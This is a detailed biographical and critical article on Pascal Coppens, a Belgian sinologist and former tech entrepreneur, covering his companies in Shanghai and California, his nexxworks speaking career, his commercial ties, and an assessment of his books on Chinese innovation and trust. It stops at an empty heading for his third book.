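# Pascal Coppens: his career, books and commentary on Chinese technology

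## Education and companies in China and California, 1996–2017

Pascal Coppens is a Belgian sinologist (someone trained in Chinese language, history and culture) and a former technology entrepreneur who worked in Shanghai and California. Business audiences in Belgium and the Netherlands know him for his three books on Chinese innovation and his talks on the subject, which he has given with the Belgian company nexxworks since 2018.

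Most published information about Coppens's life before 2018 comes from agencies that sell his talks. Their biographies differ on dates and titles, and several share whole sentences, so their agreement is weak evidence. Coppens gave a fuller account in a late 2021 podcast interview, The Rich Robinson Show's *Pascal Coppens on why entrepreneurs should be confident with China's fast-paced innovation*. He was speaking from memory, but his dates are mostly consistent with each other, and a few company pages and press releases from the period support parts of his account.

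### Ghent, Brussels and Beijing

Coppens comes from Ghent and began studying at the university there in 1988. By his second year he was taking both Chinese and Japanese, before settling on Chinese. In 1990 he travelled through China for two months, mostly by train, and found that nobody understood his Chinese after more than a year of classes. The first person to speak to him in Guangzhou did so in English and offered him a fake student card. The card was ready in ten minutes and halved his fares. Thirty years later he was still telling the story as an example of Chinese speed. On a second trip, in 1993, he travelled through the poorer west of the country and went home on the Trans-Siberian railway.

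Coppens is a sinologist by training, with a master's in Eastern languages and cultures from Ghent. London Speaker Bureau's *Pascal Coppens* and Coursalytics' *Pascal Coppens*, a profile in a directory of executive courses, both list the degree.

The level of Coppens's degree from Brussels is uncertain. Speakers Associates' *Pascal Coppens* lists a business engineering degree from Solvay Business School without giving its level. London Speaker Bureau lists a bachelor's from the Free University of Brussels, as does the biography printed with *De blinde vlekken van het Westen voor Chinese innovatie* (2025), his essay for the Flemish-Chinese Chamber of Commerce on the West's blind spots about Chinese innovation. Coursalytics lists two bachelor's degrees, one from each institution, but these are almost certainly the same course, because Solvay is the university's business school and *handelsingenieur*,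 the title Coursalytics gives for one of them, is Dutch for business engineer. The full course traditionally took five years, and Belgium had no bachelor's degrees until the reforms of the early 2000s. Coppens probably completed the first stage, which corresponds to today's bachelor's, and some agencies left out the level.

Coppens studied in Beijing from 1996 to 1997. London Speaker Bureau says he attended the Capital University of Economics, and Coursalytics also lists a course in language and business at Beijing Foreign Studies University. In 1999, the European Commission selected him for the EU-China Junior Managers Training Program, which prepared young Europeans for management jobs in China. Coursalytics lists his subjects there as Chinese and business, and calls the qualification an "EU Training Degree", which is probably a certificate rather than another university degree.

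### Shanghai Bell

Coppens then joined the French telecommunications group Alcatel in Shanghai, in 1999 by his own account and in 2000 according to Speakers Associates. The agencies often write that his career started there. However, Coursalytics has an undated entry, which appears to be earlier, listing him as export manager for China at two Belgian firms, Exotic Plant and Forpex, so he may have been selling to Chinese customers before Alcatel hired him.

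Coppens worked for Shanghai Bell, Alcatel's joint venture in China. The Bell telephone company of Antwerp and Chinese state partners set it up in the early 1980s, soon after Deng Xiaoping opened the country to foreign firms, and it built digital telephone exchanges. Alcatel later took over the Antwerp company. Peter Hinssen, the co-founder of nexxworks, worked at Alcatel in Antwerp as a young engineer in the 1990s. In his foreword to Coppens's *China's New Normal* (2019), he recalls the managers who had gone to China to establish the venture. They included Julien De Wilde, later head of Alcatel in Belgium, and Bert De Graeve, who went on to run the public broadcaster VRT and then the industrial group Bekaert. Hinssen writes that they came home with stories of huge markets and huge frustrations. Much of what Belgian boardrooms knew about China thus came from this company. Coppens arrived well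 after these managers and in a more junior job. The venture is now called Nokia Shanghai Bell.

He worked in sales and marketing, and what he remembers best is losing to Huawei. Alcatel would send two or three people to pitch to one of the state telephone operators, and Huawei would follow with twelve or fifteen. Huawei agreed to terms that Alcatel thought unreasonable, such as free customer service almost around the clock, and it won many of the tenders. Coppens says Alcatel had the better products at the time, but he was on the losing side and no second witness confirms his account. Still, he saw Huawei compete when it was a challenger in its home market, which few of the Europeans who now lecture on Chinese competition did.

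### Wind River and California

In his own account, Coppens went straight from Alcatel to an American software company, but Coursalytics lists a job in between, as export manager for South East Asia at Eonic Systems, a company from Aarschot in Flanders. Design & Reuse's *Wind River nabs open-source, DSP software firms* reported that Eonic made programming tools for digital signal processors, chips that do the fast, repetitive arithmetic needed to turn radio waves, sound or radar echoes into usable data. In April 2001 Wind River, a Californian maker of software for phones, network equipment and other devices, announced that it was buying Eonic's main product, Virtuoso, and hiring key staff who worked on it (Wind River, 2001). The announcement does not name Coppens, but the purchase is the most likely explanation of how he came to work for Wind River. It also fits his remark that headquarters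 wanted him because he knew one specific product well.

Wind River renamed the product VSPWorks. Large signal-processing systems can contain tens or hundreds of processors, and VSPWorks let engineers program them as if they were one. A developer could put a task on any processor, and the software handled the traffic between them. Wind River (2002) named radar, sonar, imaging and satellite systems as its main opportunity, followed by telephone base stations. According to Coursalytics, Coppens worked at the company as business development manager for Asia Pacific and as product marketing manager.

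The second of these probably took him to California in 2003, when the telecommunications industry was in a slump and layoffs were widespread. He had expected Silicon Valley to be faster than Shanghai but found it slower. He illustrates this, half joking, with his household move. In Shanghai, about ten movers packed everything within hours, while in San Francisco three men who took frequent cigarette breaks needed a day to unload it. He added that he would not call Wind River slow. Intel bought the company in 2009.

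### Polycore

Every agency biography describes Coppens as a co-founder of PolyCore Software in Silicon Valley, and Speakers Associates dates the founding to 2004. However, the company gives its founding year as 2003. BDTI's *PolyCore Tools Designed to Ease Multicore Communications* (2008), a trade article, gives the same year and names one founder, chief executive Sven Brehmer. Coursalytics lists Coppens as vice-president of marketing.

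He may still have been a co-founder, since trade articles about small firms tend to name only the chief executive, and some circumstantial evidence supports the claim. Brehmer had been a senior director at Wind River, and PolyCore's head of sales had worked there too (PolyCore Software, 2011). There was also a link to Ghent, where the PolyCore engineer who wrote *Software must take full advantage of multicore platforms* (EE Times, 2005) said he was based. But Coppens is named as a co-founder only in the biographies, and he did not mention PolyCore when he discussed these years on the podcast.

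PolyCore worked on a problem close to the one VSPWorks had addressed. Chipmakers were putting several processing cores, often of different kinds, on one chip, and programmers had to make the cores exchange data. PolyCore sold two tools for this. Poly-Generator took an engineer's file describing the cores and the links between them, worked out the shortest routes and turned the file into program code. Poly-Messenger carried the messages while the system ran. If the engineer later added a core, the application did not have to change. PolyCore was still in business under Brehmer in May 2015, when Coppens had been back in China for about ten years.

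### His own companies in Shanghai

Coppens returned at the end of 2004 or in 2005 and started a company that represented European and American technology firms in China. He was again working in digital signal processing. His clients were mid-sized or family businesses, some with perhaps a hundred million dollars in revenue, that had sold a few products to a Chinese city they had never heard of and wondered whether they could sell more. At first the company only sold its clients' products. Then Chinese buyers wanted support and changes to the products, so Coppens hired people for customer service, marketing and development, and eventually had a team of forty engineers.

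In the interview, Coppens says Western buyers asked many questions about whether a system suited their purpose, while Chinese buyers in the 2000s asked for the catalogue, wanted the best and most expensive item in it, and then applied for government money to pay for it. Experts were scarce, so the institutes and companies had university students work on the equipment, though many had never used anything like it. Coppens saw a commercial reason to lecture to the students, because they would use the equipment rather than the purchasing department.

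In the 2025 essay, Coppens writes that Western high-tech products became harder to sell from 2008 on because Chinese customers said they could make such products themselves, and often they could. He was still selling software-development platforms to research institutes and technology companies in 2014. His account is good evidence of a kind that patent counts and rankings cannot provide, because he was a supplier watching his own market close, but it comes from one specialised trade.

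At least part of this business went under the name Sundance Asia, where Coursalytics lists Coppens as chief executive. Its parent, Sundance Multiprocessor Technology, is a British firm that has made processor boards and modules since 1989, according to Texas Instruments' *Sundance Multiprocessor Technology*. Sundance's *Honey…I Shrunk the Basestation* (2010), a press release for a signal-processing platform with a radio module, gives Coppens as the contact at Sundance Asia Ltd, with a Hong Kong telephone number. It is unclear whether he owned the company or ran it for the British parent. Sundance now lists an outside distributor in Beijing for China.

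Letsface is the venture the agencies promote most, though it is the least documented. London Speaker Bureau dates it to 2010 and calls it "the first offline digital community platform for premium global brands in China". The other biographies repeat the phrase with small changes, and none explains how a platform can be both offline and digital. Presumably it helped expensive brands keep in touch with people who visited their shops. Coppens was founder and chief executive. The biographies name no customers, investors or sales figures and do not mention how the venture ended. Coppens left it out of his account in the podcast, where he described the years up to 2016 as those of the signal-processing business. The dates show that he ran the two at the same time for some of that period.

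The last company is Sinnolabs. Speakers Associates writes that Coppens "created" it, but Focus on Belgium's *Innovation nurtured by Shanghai-based Belgian entrepreneurs* (2016), which covered the launch on 5 July 2016, credits the idea to Philippe Snel, a Belgian business lawyer in Shanghai. Sinnolabs was an accelerator that would choose a handful of established Belgian firms, mainly in green technology, recycling, new materials and health care, and guide them through Chinese regulation, law and business culture. The money came from Belgium's Federal Holding and Investment Company, the Solvay group and two Chinese companies. The co-founders came from three firms, Moore Stephens, Riverbanks and PaCoVision, and the article does not name Coppens. PaCoVision looks like a contraction of his name, which would make him a co-founder, but this is a guess. Coursalytics lists him as Sinnolabs' director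 for Europe, which would fit his coming move home. The biographies do not mention how many companies Sinnolabs brought to China or whether it still operates.

Coppens moved back to Belgium for family reasons. He dates the move to 2016, but London Speaker Bureau dates it to 2017. For fun, he began telling companies about his time in China, and nexxworks (2018) announced him as a speaker in March 2018.

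### How many years in China?

Speakers Associates says Coppens lived and worked in Shanghai and Beijing for twenty years, and in San Francisco for several more. London Speaker Bureau says he spent two decades in China and Silicon Valley combined. The Conference Board's *Pascal Coppens* makes the strongest claim, that he has twenty years of hands-on entrepreneurial experience in China.

By his own dates, Coppens spent about a year in Beijing from 1996, about four years in Shanghai from 1999, and eleven or twelve more in China after his return from California, roughly seventeen in total. The podcast's "almost 20 years" is generous but fair, and London Speaker Bureau's version is about right. The Conference Board's version is wrong, because he was a student in the first of those years and an employee in the next four. He ran his own companies in China for eleven or twelve years; Speakers Associates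 gives eleven. He spent one or two years in San Francisco, not "several".

The largest number of years comes from Coppens himself, who thanks his wife in the dedication of his 2019 book for her patience through "27 years of my wild China adventures". That points to 1992, between his first two journeys to China and before he lived there. The number is an affectionate one that covers his whole involvement with the country, so it is consistent with the other figures but is not a count of his working years.

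### What he knows at first hand

Coppens sold technology to Chinese institutes and companies for most of the period from 1999 to 2016, competed with Huawei for tenders, and paid and managed Chinese engineers. He saw directly how such customers bought, how quickly local rivals learned, and what it took to keep a small foreign-run company going in Shanghai. He also knows start-ups first-hand, although none of his own is known to have grown large. The agencies say he "employed, partnered and competed with hundreds of Chinese innovators", but his team numbered forty, so most of those hundreds must have been partners or competitors. For developments after 2017, he relies on reading, contacts and several visits a year, many of them tours he leads for executives.

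Selling signal-processing tools for radar and base stations did not teach Coppens how a laboratory trains a language model, although signal processing and artificial intelligence share some mathematics. His biographies list no research post in any field. The only mention of an AI business is in me.sh's *Pascal Coppens*, an unreliable online profile, which says he launched Tweedle, a sales assistant for luxury shops, in 2017. He also did not work in government, defence or diplomacy. Some of his customers may well have been building radars, and he would have known what they ordered, but he had to infer what the Chinese government meant to do with the results, like any other outside observer.

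## Speaker, teacher and media commentator since 2018

### Joining nexxworks

In March 2018, Coppens joined nexxworks, which sells companies talks and study trips about innovation, and the talks he had started giving for fun became his job. In the acknowledgements of his first book, a year later, he writes that he has not been active as a technology entrepreneur since 2018 and feels "like a phoenix reborn".

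The company had good reason to want him because it was increasingly interested in China. It used to take its clients to Silicon Valley, and Hinssen's foreword to the same book describes how it began visiting Chinese start-ups in the same way. After a week in Shanghai and Shenzhen, Hinssen flew straight to California and felt he had gone back in time. Coppens had already been a guest speaker at nexxworks. Rik Vera, then its chairman, said in the company's announcement that it was no longer possible to inspire people about radical innovation without talking about China.

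Coppens said, "Nexxworks is the megaphone that enables me to jolt Western companies awake". The company billed him as a "China Evangelist". His current biographies use "China expert", but the older title fairly describes the job, which was to persuade executives who thought of China as a cheap workshop to study it. He is now a partner in nexxworks, so he may share in its results as well as earning his own fees.

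### Talks, tours and teaching

Coppens gives close to 100 keynote talks a year, according to Speakers Associates, London Speaker Bureau Asia and The Conference Board, which probably got the number from him or from each other. That is about two talks a week, which is plausible for a full-time speaker with a small repertoire. Speakers Associates offers four of his talks. Three share their titles with his books, and the fourth, "Decoding China", covers the different generations of Chinese business leaders and the mistakes Westerners make with them.

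The agency's client list includes Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Walmart, Procter & Gamble, Rabobank, EY, PwC and Huawei. Mathias Lambers, who headed Procter & Gamble in Belgium and Luxembourg, gave the most specific account of what a talk achieved. He wrote that after Coppens spoke there in September 2019, a group of young employees formed a "New Normal" team to challenge the company's processes, and that the team reported regularly to the Belgian management. His account, a testimonial for a sales page, is decent evidence that Coppens can get an audience to act, but it doesn't show whether he was right about China.

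The marketing for Coppens' talks often makes bolder claims than his books do. nexxworks' *A different view on a country in transition*, a page advertising his talks, states flatly that China will be the world's largest economy by 2028. In *China's Next Miracle* (2026), Coppens uses 2035 and treats the idea as a hypothesis to reason from. Speakers Associates credits him with naming, in 2019, ten sectors where China would set the standard by 2025, but his 2019 book covers eight industries. The books are therefore a better source for judging his forecasts.

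A May 2025 trade trip to Hangzhou, which Coppens did not lead, gives an idea of what executives see on his tours of China. The governor of West Flanders, Carl Decaluwé, led the party, and the VRT journalist Veerle De Vos went along. De Vos (2025) reported in *Who will win the innovation race?* that the first stop was a "dark factory" belonging to Robam, a maker of kitchen appliances. Ten people work there now, down from 260, and the lights stay off to save electricity. Visitors, including Coppens when he travels with such groups, can see that the robots work, but they cannot tell from one showpiece how many Chinese factories look like it.

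Coppens's teaching is better documented than most of his career. He teaches regularly on the General Management Programme at CEDEP, an executive-education centre in Fontainebleau, according to Wim Wuyts, a programme director there. The programme trains senior managers from companies such as L'Oréal, LVMH and Tata Steel. Wuyts writes this in an endorsement at the front of *Kunnen we China vertrouwen?* (2022), the Dutch edition of Coppens's second book, and adds that the material appeals to Chinese as well as Western participants. Speakers Associates says Coppens also teaches at London Business School and advises boards, but it doesn't name a course or any of the boards. The Conference Board, a research organisation whose members are mostly large companies, lists him as a senior fellow at its Economy, Strategy & Finance Center in Europe.

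### Online audience

Coppens has a YouTube channel, Pascal's China Lens, with more than 65,000 subscribers and 4 million views, according to Speakers Associates. The Conference Board credits him with over 100,000 followers, a count that includes LinkedIn and podcasts. His 2025 biography for the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce lists 80,000 subscribers for his YouTube channel and newsletter combined.

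Coppens says the newsletter, *This Month in China*, covers "groundbreaking" Chinese innovations and inventions. A reader who relied on it would learn a lot about successes but probably little about failures. He also presents the podcast Radar with Hinssen and Steven Van Belleghem, another nexxworks speaker.

In spring 2020 the pandemic stopped Coppens's talks and made his tours impossible, and many clients had not yet moved to webinars. He still posted about China every day. Answering comments usually took him about an hour, but during the lockdown it took four or five, and the comments had turned hostile. It made little difference whether he wrote about 5G, sustainability or self-driving cars. He kept replying for eight weeks, then put aside a planned sequel to his first book because he thought that showing off more Chinese innovations might defeat his aim of inspiring Western companies.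 He wrote his second book about trust instead, and he is open about how his audience's mood influenced that choice.

### Interviews, articles and podcasts

Much of his published commentary appears in outlets that serve companies trading with China. Horsten's *Interview with Pascal Coppens* (2022) is an extract from an interview that the Belgian-Chinese Chamber of Commerce published on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, on 13 October 2022. Coppens said that Westerners saw Beijing's measures against Alibaba, private tutoring and video games as a crackdown, while the Chinese saw them as the next step towards a level playing field. He described Beijing as "not so much about control and power, as it is about progress" and advised Belgian companies not to jump to conclusions from negative reports.

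In that interview, he said China's work on poverty and consumption conflicted with the Western image of a country that violates human rights. The two do not conflict, because a government can reduce poverty and violate human rights at the same time.

His 2025 essay for the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce also appeared in English on the nexxworks site on 31 January, as *The West's Blind Spots on Chinese Innovation*. It opens at San Francisco airport in June 2023, where Coppens told a border officer that he had come to speak about Chinese innovation and the officer asked whether that wasn't an oxymoron. Coppens argues that arrogance used to blind the West to Chinese innovation and that fear does now. He thinks Westerners focus too much on Beijing, dismiss Chinese exports as surplus production, and expect an economic crisis to end the innovation.

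The agencies call him a regular guest on VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. He appeared, for example, in an episode of the VRT NWS podcast *China voorbij de muur* ("China beyond the wall") about Chinese technology, from the AI company DeepSeek to flying cars, and whether Europe should compete with it, block it or cooperate. Going by the dates of later episodes, it came out in February or March 2025. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's technological advance* lists Coppens as one of five guests, along with the journalist Leen Vervaeke and the businessman Bart Horsten. This is a better setting for testing his views than a keynote, where he speaks alone.

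Tom Van de Weghe, a former China correspondent, presented the episode with De Vos. He had endorsed Coppens's second book before publication, writing that readers could find it very interesting without agreeing with everything in it, and that it was up to them to develop a more critical view.

Coppens was more willing to talk about China's failures on a Dutch podcast in early 2026, when European leaders were travelling to Beijing to see Xi Jinping. He called China an "engineering state", a term the analyst Dan Wang had popularised the year before for a state that attacks problems with scale, speed and technology. According to the hosts' summary, Coppens said this approach produces leaps in automation, AI, biotechnology and green industry, but also makes the mistakes gigantic. That concession does not appear in the advertisements for his talks. He thought Westerners notice the gadgets and miss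 a duller revolution in factories, supply chains and productivity. He said companies used to go to China to get rich, but should now go as they would to a gym, because their competitors are there.

### Commercial interests

Coppens earns his living from demand for talks and tours about China, so he has a reason to present the country as fast-moving, surprising and urgent. He has less reason to present it as benign, since a frightening China attracts audiences just as well. The advertisements give companies deadlines to prepare for Chinese leadership in innovation: "some 10 years" according to nexxworks, and about five according to Speakers Associates, writing later. The belief that China has stalled would hurt his business, and he often argues against it. He may well be right, but he would have a motive to argue this even if he were wrong.

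The tours also depend on visas and on Chinese companies willing to receive visitors. When Coppens told his closest friends that his second book would be called *Can We Trust China?*, every one of them asked whether China would still let him in. He writes that he was risking his future as a China expert to make a point. He published under that title and still leads tours, so he does not seem to have lost access. This was a mild test, though, because he already answers in the preface that you can trust China if you understand the context better.

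Speakers Associates lists Huawei as a client but doesn't say when Coppens spoke there, on what, or for how much. A talk for Huawei would not be unusual for a business speaker, and most of the named clients are Western. He also came to respect the company long before it could have hired him, when he was losing tenders to it at Shanghai Bell. But Huawei is one of his standard examples. In his third book, Coppens includes it among the private companies that had considerably less government support than state-owned ones, and Huawei has an obvious interest in people believing this. An academic who had taken a fee from the company would normally have to disclose it next to such a claim, and Coppens's readers should at least know about the connection.

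His ties to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce are easier to trace. Investors in China founded the chamber, which helps Flemish companies do business there and Chinese companies invest in Flanders. The chamber's edition of his 2025 essay also advertised a trip to Hangzhou by Decaluwé, who had endorsed Coppens's second book. According to the invitation, *Book launch China's Next Miracle by Pascal Coppens*, the chamber, nexxworks and the Belgian bank KBC launched his third book on 2 December 2025. The chamber and nexxworks both gain when more Belgian managers take an interest in China, and Coppens is unlikely to face tough criticism at either, though these ties are not improper.

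London Speaker Bureau Asia adds that China Daily and China News Service, both Chinese state media, have featured the third book. The bureau gives no dates and does not say whether they interviewed him, reviewed the book or only announced it. Such coverage would suggest that his message is welcome in Beijing, but it would not show that he had shaped it to please anyone there.

These interests give little reason to doubt what Coppens says he saw as a supplier in Shanghai. They give more reason to question his forecasts and his choice of examples, since successes make better material than failures. He did seek other opinions before publishing. The readers he thanks in the second book include Van de Weghe and Rob de Wijk, a Dutch security analyst.

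The introduction to *China's Next Miracle* is the closest Coppens comes to a reply on bias. He writes that experts who favour China exaggerate America's problems, those who favour America exaggerate China's, and the neutral China expert is "a rapidly dying breed". He borrows the Italian philosopher Mario Perniola's distinction between communication, which tries to steer its audience, and information, which gives people facts and lets them choose their own direction. Coppens says his book aims to provide more information.

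The distinction is useful, but it counts against his own book. In the same introduction he offers the book as an "antidote" to Western media coverage, and in the acknowledgments he hopes it will help Europe and Western companies "wake up". Both aims fit Perniola's definition of communication. In his reply he also treats bias as a matter of ideology and does not address who pays the expert.

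## The argument of his three books

Coppens makes a different argument in each of his three books, but in all of them he maintains that Westerners pay too much attention to the government in Beijing and too little to China's ordinary people and private companies.

### China's New Normal (2019)

The Dutch edition of *China's New Normal* came out in May 2019 and the English one later that year. Coppens borrowed the title from Xi Jinping, who in 2014 declared a "New Normal" of slower, more balanced growth. Coppens thinks innovation is a better measure of China than growth figures, and he argues that the country moved from copying to innovating in about 2013.

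That year, he writes, young entrepreneurs began to believe they could become the next Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. Consumers discovered their power, and the first big wave of Chinese experts came home from America and Europe to start companies. He lists possible causes, including the 2008 Olympics, Xi's appointment and, jokingly, the Year of the Snake, but does not choose between them.

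Coppens bases the 2013 date on his own experience in Shanghai. His statistics describe China in about 2018, when it had 149 unicorns (private companies worth more than a billion dollars), three more than the United States, and filed 40% of the world's patent applications. They show how far China had come by then, but not that 2013 was the turning point. He has also used other dates. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2019), he said everybody wanted to target the consumer after 2008, and in another article that year he expected manufacturing to move from "made in China" to "created in China" by 2023. A gradual change that reached some industries before others would fit all of this better than a single turning point.

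Coppens credits China's innovation mainly to "the urgent desire of 1.4 billion Chinese to live a better life", and much less to Xi, Alibaba or Tencent, the owner of WeChat. In *AI will rewrite every industry in the world* (Hinssen, 2019), he explains that demanding consumers force companies to add features quickly, which is how WeChat came to combine chatting, shopping and paying years before Facebook's founder announced payments for WhatsApp. The fast market then attracts talented people, who speed it up further.

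But Indians want a better life too, so that wish alone cannot explain why China moved first. In the same interview, Coppens also credits ruthless competition and a government that needs innovation to catch up with richer countries. With these added, his explanation is plausible, but consumers account for much less of it.

Coppens calls the companies that came out of this "phoenixes". A phoenix is less than six years old or has totally reinvented itself within the past six years. He writes that Western founders dream of a unicorn, which is rare and unique, while Chinese founders want a company that can rise from its own ashes. Phoenixes combine a start-up's appetite for risk with the security of a larger investor or partner.

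Hinssen's *What we can learn from Chinese phoenix companies* repeats three of Coppens's examples. BYD went from batteries to electric cars, and Xiaomi started with cheap phones that looked like Apple's. The third is CRRC, a state-owned train builder almost 150 years old, whose renewal began when the government split its predecessor in two around 2002, well outside the six years. If "phoenix" covers both CRRC and a two-year-old app, it means little more than a successful Chinese company.

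### The S-curve and the N-curve

Coppens's most original idea in the first book is about the order in which a start-up raises money, wins customers and innovates. He explained it in nexxworks' *How the Chinese N-curve will set the standard for innovation* (2019), an extract from the book. On the Western S-curve, a start-up first innovates with little money. Once it has a good product, investors pay for expansion, sales climb and the company spends a smaller share of its budget on innovation. Growth eventually levels off.

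The Chinese N-curve roughly follows a company's funds, which rise, fall and rise again. In the first phase, which lasts about two years in consumer markets, the start-up raises as much cash as it can and spends it on winning customers. It may face hundreds of well-funded rivals, and innovation would usually slow it down. The winner ends up with about half the market and the runner-up with a quarter.

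In the second phase, giants such as Alibaba and Tencent invest in the surviving companies. Prices are now low and customers expect a lot, so the companies compete on quality. They hire hundreds of researchers and developers, buy technology abroad and spend their money quickly. The third phase begins when a company is about four years old. The market consolidates and government regulation catches up. The company now has customers, funding and a good product, and it grows faster than a Western company at the same stage.

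Coppens had raised money in Europe, where he could persuade investors with a prototype, a team and a smart strategy. In China, hardly anyone listened until he talked about his network and the top brands that had already signed up. A Chinese corporate investor then gave him money. He does not name the business, but the brands suggest it was Letsface.

This is good evidence of what investors wanted to hear. His claims about time spans and market shares are weaker because he gives no data for them. The curve also describes companies that survived, and in his third book Coppens calls China's well-known private companies "the sole survivors". He notes that Facebook, Airbnb and Uber also grew this way, so the difference, if he is right, is that Chinese companies do it in every industry.

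Coppens wrote in the extract that deep breakthroughs were becoming rarer, since there are only so many formulas for shampoo. That claim now looks weak, because mRNA vaccines and ChatGPT both became available within four years, and both came out of the slow, research-first innovation that he thought was fading.

### Eight industries

The first book has a chapter on each of eight industries: security, media and entertainment, retail, finance and insurance, mobility, manufacturing, health, and education. Artificial intelligence is a theme in all eight chapters.

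Coppens argues that Chinese manufacturers win by thinking small. In *Why MICRO is the new BIG in business* (nexxworks, 2019), he describes designers who expect others to copy and improve their work, and often get the improved version back. He argues that speed protects a design better than the law does, because a patent takes three years and consumers want a new phone every three months. Companies make many small improvements and test each one on the market. Their small teams have their own resources, and a team that succeeds gets more.

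His best examples, however, are Meituan and Tencent, which mostly make software, and a factory cannot change its product as cheaply as an app developer can. Meituan copied the American discount site Groupon about 18 months after Groupon launched, and within a year China had 5,000 such sites. Meituan outlasted its rivals, and in 2019 the magazine Fast Company named it the most innovative company in the world. Tencent, his model of small teams, has more than 500 product groups.

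The free exchange of designs is also hard to reconcile with the N-curve extract, in which he writes that Chinese start-ups share little that competitors could use against them. Perhaps parts suppliers share and consumer brands do not, but he does not make that distinction in either article.

### Can We Trust China? (2022)

On the last day of 2019, Coppens decided to write a sequel, *China's New Normal 2.0*. He wanted to describe how China was building the world's most advanced infrastructure, and how this would attract talent and entrepreneurs from Indonesia to Mexico, as America's had done before. He dropped the plan because of the hostile comments he received during the first lockdown. His short e-book *China's Ever Normal* (Coppens, 2020) still listed eight ways in which Chinese organisations reinvent themselves, but his next full book was about trust. The Dutch edition, *Kunnen we China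 vertrouwen?*, came out in early 2022, and the English one, *Can We Trust China?*, followed on 6 June.

Coppens opens with the pandemic, when he thinks the West lost valuable time through distrust. China gave the virus's genetic sequence to the World Health Organization on 11 January 2020, he writes, and two days later the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine. Belgium locked down two months after China did and was badly prepared. He is right that Western governments wasted the warning they had. But the sequence is an awkward example of Chinese openness, because a team under the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen published it without official permission and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day.

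He then examines trust in eight circles, from the inside out:

1. the individual
2. family and friends
3. company and team
4. network and group
5. system and Party
6. nation and people
7. world and planet
8. universe and culture

The order fits his complaint that Westerners fear China's driver, meaning Xi or the Party, and overlook its engine, the 1.4 billion citizens. He learned about trust from people he met. On a Yangtze boat in 1991, a couple from Wuhan won him over completely by spending two days answering the questions his Chinese studies had left unanswered. They then asked him to marry the wife so that she could get a Belgian passport, but he declined.

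Before the circles, Coppens sets out nine pairs of opposing views, one through Western glasses and one through Chinese glasses. In one pair, the Western view is that everything from China is junk, and the Chinese view is that people who won't pay get junk. The Chinese view adds something, since a buyer who insists on the lowest price shares the blame for the quality. In the last pair, the Western view is that China violates human rights, and the Chinese view is that the West does. Both can be true, so the Chinese view does not answer the Western charge.

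Coppens believes that Westerners tend to think in "or" and Chinese people in "and". He recommends thinking like a quantum computer, whose qubits can hold a mixture of 0 and 1. He wrongly claims that five qubits make an algorithm 32 times faster, but his argument doesn't depend on this. His warning against seeing China as a monolith is more useful. Beijing has to win over local governments, state companies and sometimes even the army, and its directives can reveal more about those struggles than about its plans for the world.

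Coppens answers the title question by saying that context makes trust possible. He argues that people can learn only from those they trust, so Westerners who want to learn from China must first learn to trust it. But his first book opens with a counterexample, Lieven Bauwens, who brought the industrial revolution to Ghent in 1798 by smuggling parts of a British spinning machine there in sacks of coffee. Coppens himself learned a great deal from Huawei while it was beating him. A company can study its Chinese rivals closely without trusting them or their government.

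### Trust and human rights

The hardest test of his answer is Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Coppens counts "police state", "forced labour" and "concentration camps" among the loaded words that make Westerners hostile. He adds that he wants people to let go of the emotion, without ignoring the dark side of Chinese politics or giving up their values. Two sections of his chapter on the nation are titled "Two Uyghurs saved my life" and "Do we want to save the Uyghurs?". In the second title, he seems to question Western motives.

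The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, after both editions had appeared. It found that China had committed serious human rights violations there in the name of fighting terrorism and extremism. It judged allegations of torture and sexual violence credible, reported signs of coercion in state labour schemes, and concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejected the findings. Investigators can check a claim of "forced labour", even though the term is loaded.

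Coppens could not have used the assessment in his book, but other work was already available. Dunst (2021), in *Book Review*, summarised Sean Roberts's *The War on the Uyghurs* (2020), which explains how Beijing used the American-led war on terror as cover for persecution. Readers who absorb this context will trust Beijing less, which contradicts Coppens's assumption that more context leads to more trust.

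The assessment does not seem to have changed Coppens's approach. Six weeks later he was still contrasting China's work on poverty with its image as a violator of human rights. In his third book, he writes that this image clashes with China's strict privacy and labour laws, which protect the world's largest middle class. Such laws may well protect an office worker in Shanghai from her employer, but they are not evidence about people the state locks up without trial.

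Coppens has a better case on surveillance, where more context does remove a false fear. China has no national system that gives every citizen a three-figure social credit score, although many Westerners believed it would, and Hinssen's foreword to Coppens's first book said this would happen by 2020. China does have the cameras, the censorship and police access to personal data. In the second book, Coppens lists "privacy and data dangers" under the heading "Trust is good, control is better", a saying usually attributed to Lenin.

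Coppens describes China's system of government under the Communist Party as strongly meritocratic, efficient and successful, and he considers self-correction the country's greatest strength. He wrote that no country had overcome Covid-19 as quickly and as well as China. The Dutch text was ready on 2 March 2022, and at the end of that month Shanghai went into a two-month lockdown. Beijing did correct itself, but it did not abandon its zero-Covid policy until December, after serious harm and street protests.

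His third book also contains a blunter view of the Party, which "will always put political power above the power of money". This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 remark that Beijing is less concerned with control than with progress.

Understanding a government's reasons mainly helps people predict what it will do. An exporter who knows why Beijing acted against Alibaba and private tutoring can better guess which industry is next, and Coppens is most helpful for this kind of prediction. To trust a government, people also need it to take their interests into account, or need someone who can hold it to its promises. Beijing's fear of separatism and terrorism is easy to understand, but it gives a Uyghur no reason to trust Beijing. Foreign companies are much safer, but they too depend on courts that answer to the Party.

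The political scientist Jean-Pierre Cabestan (2015) was sceptical of a similar argument in his review *Michael Tai, US-China Relations in the Twenty-First Century*. The book blamed Sino-American difficulties mainly on a lack of trust, and Cabestan granted only that some studies of trust between states "may occasionally be pertinent". Governments also quarrel because their interests conflict, and understanding each other better does not resolve those conflicts. Coppens's answer works for a business partner one has come to know, but not for the state.

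In his endorsement, Van de Weghe praised Coppens for understanding how both ordinary Chinese people and their government think. He called the book a valuable document of its time, since reporters could no longer enter the country, but left readers to decide whether China deserves their trust. Thierry Geerts, the head of Google in Belgium, called the book an absolute must-read and, in the same endorsement, called China frightening. Most of the published praise for Coppens's books comes from endorsers, foreword writers and agencies. London Speaker Bureau Asia calls all three bestsellers in the Benelux but gives no sales figures.

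### China's Next Miracle (2025–2026)

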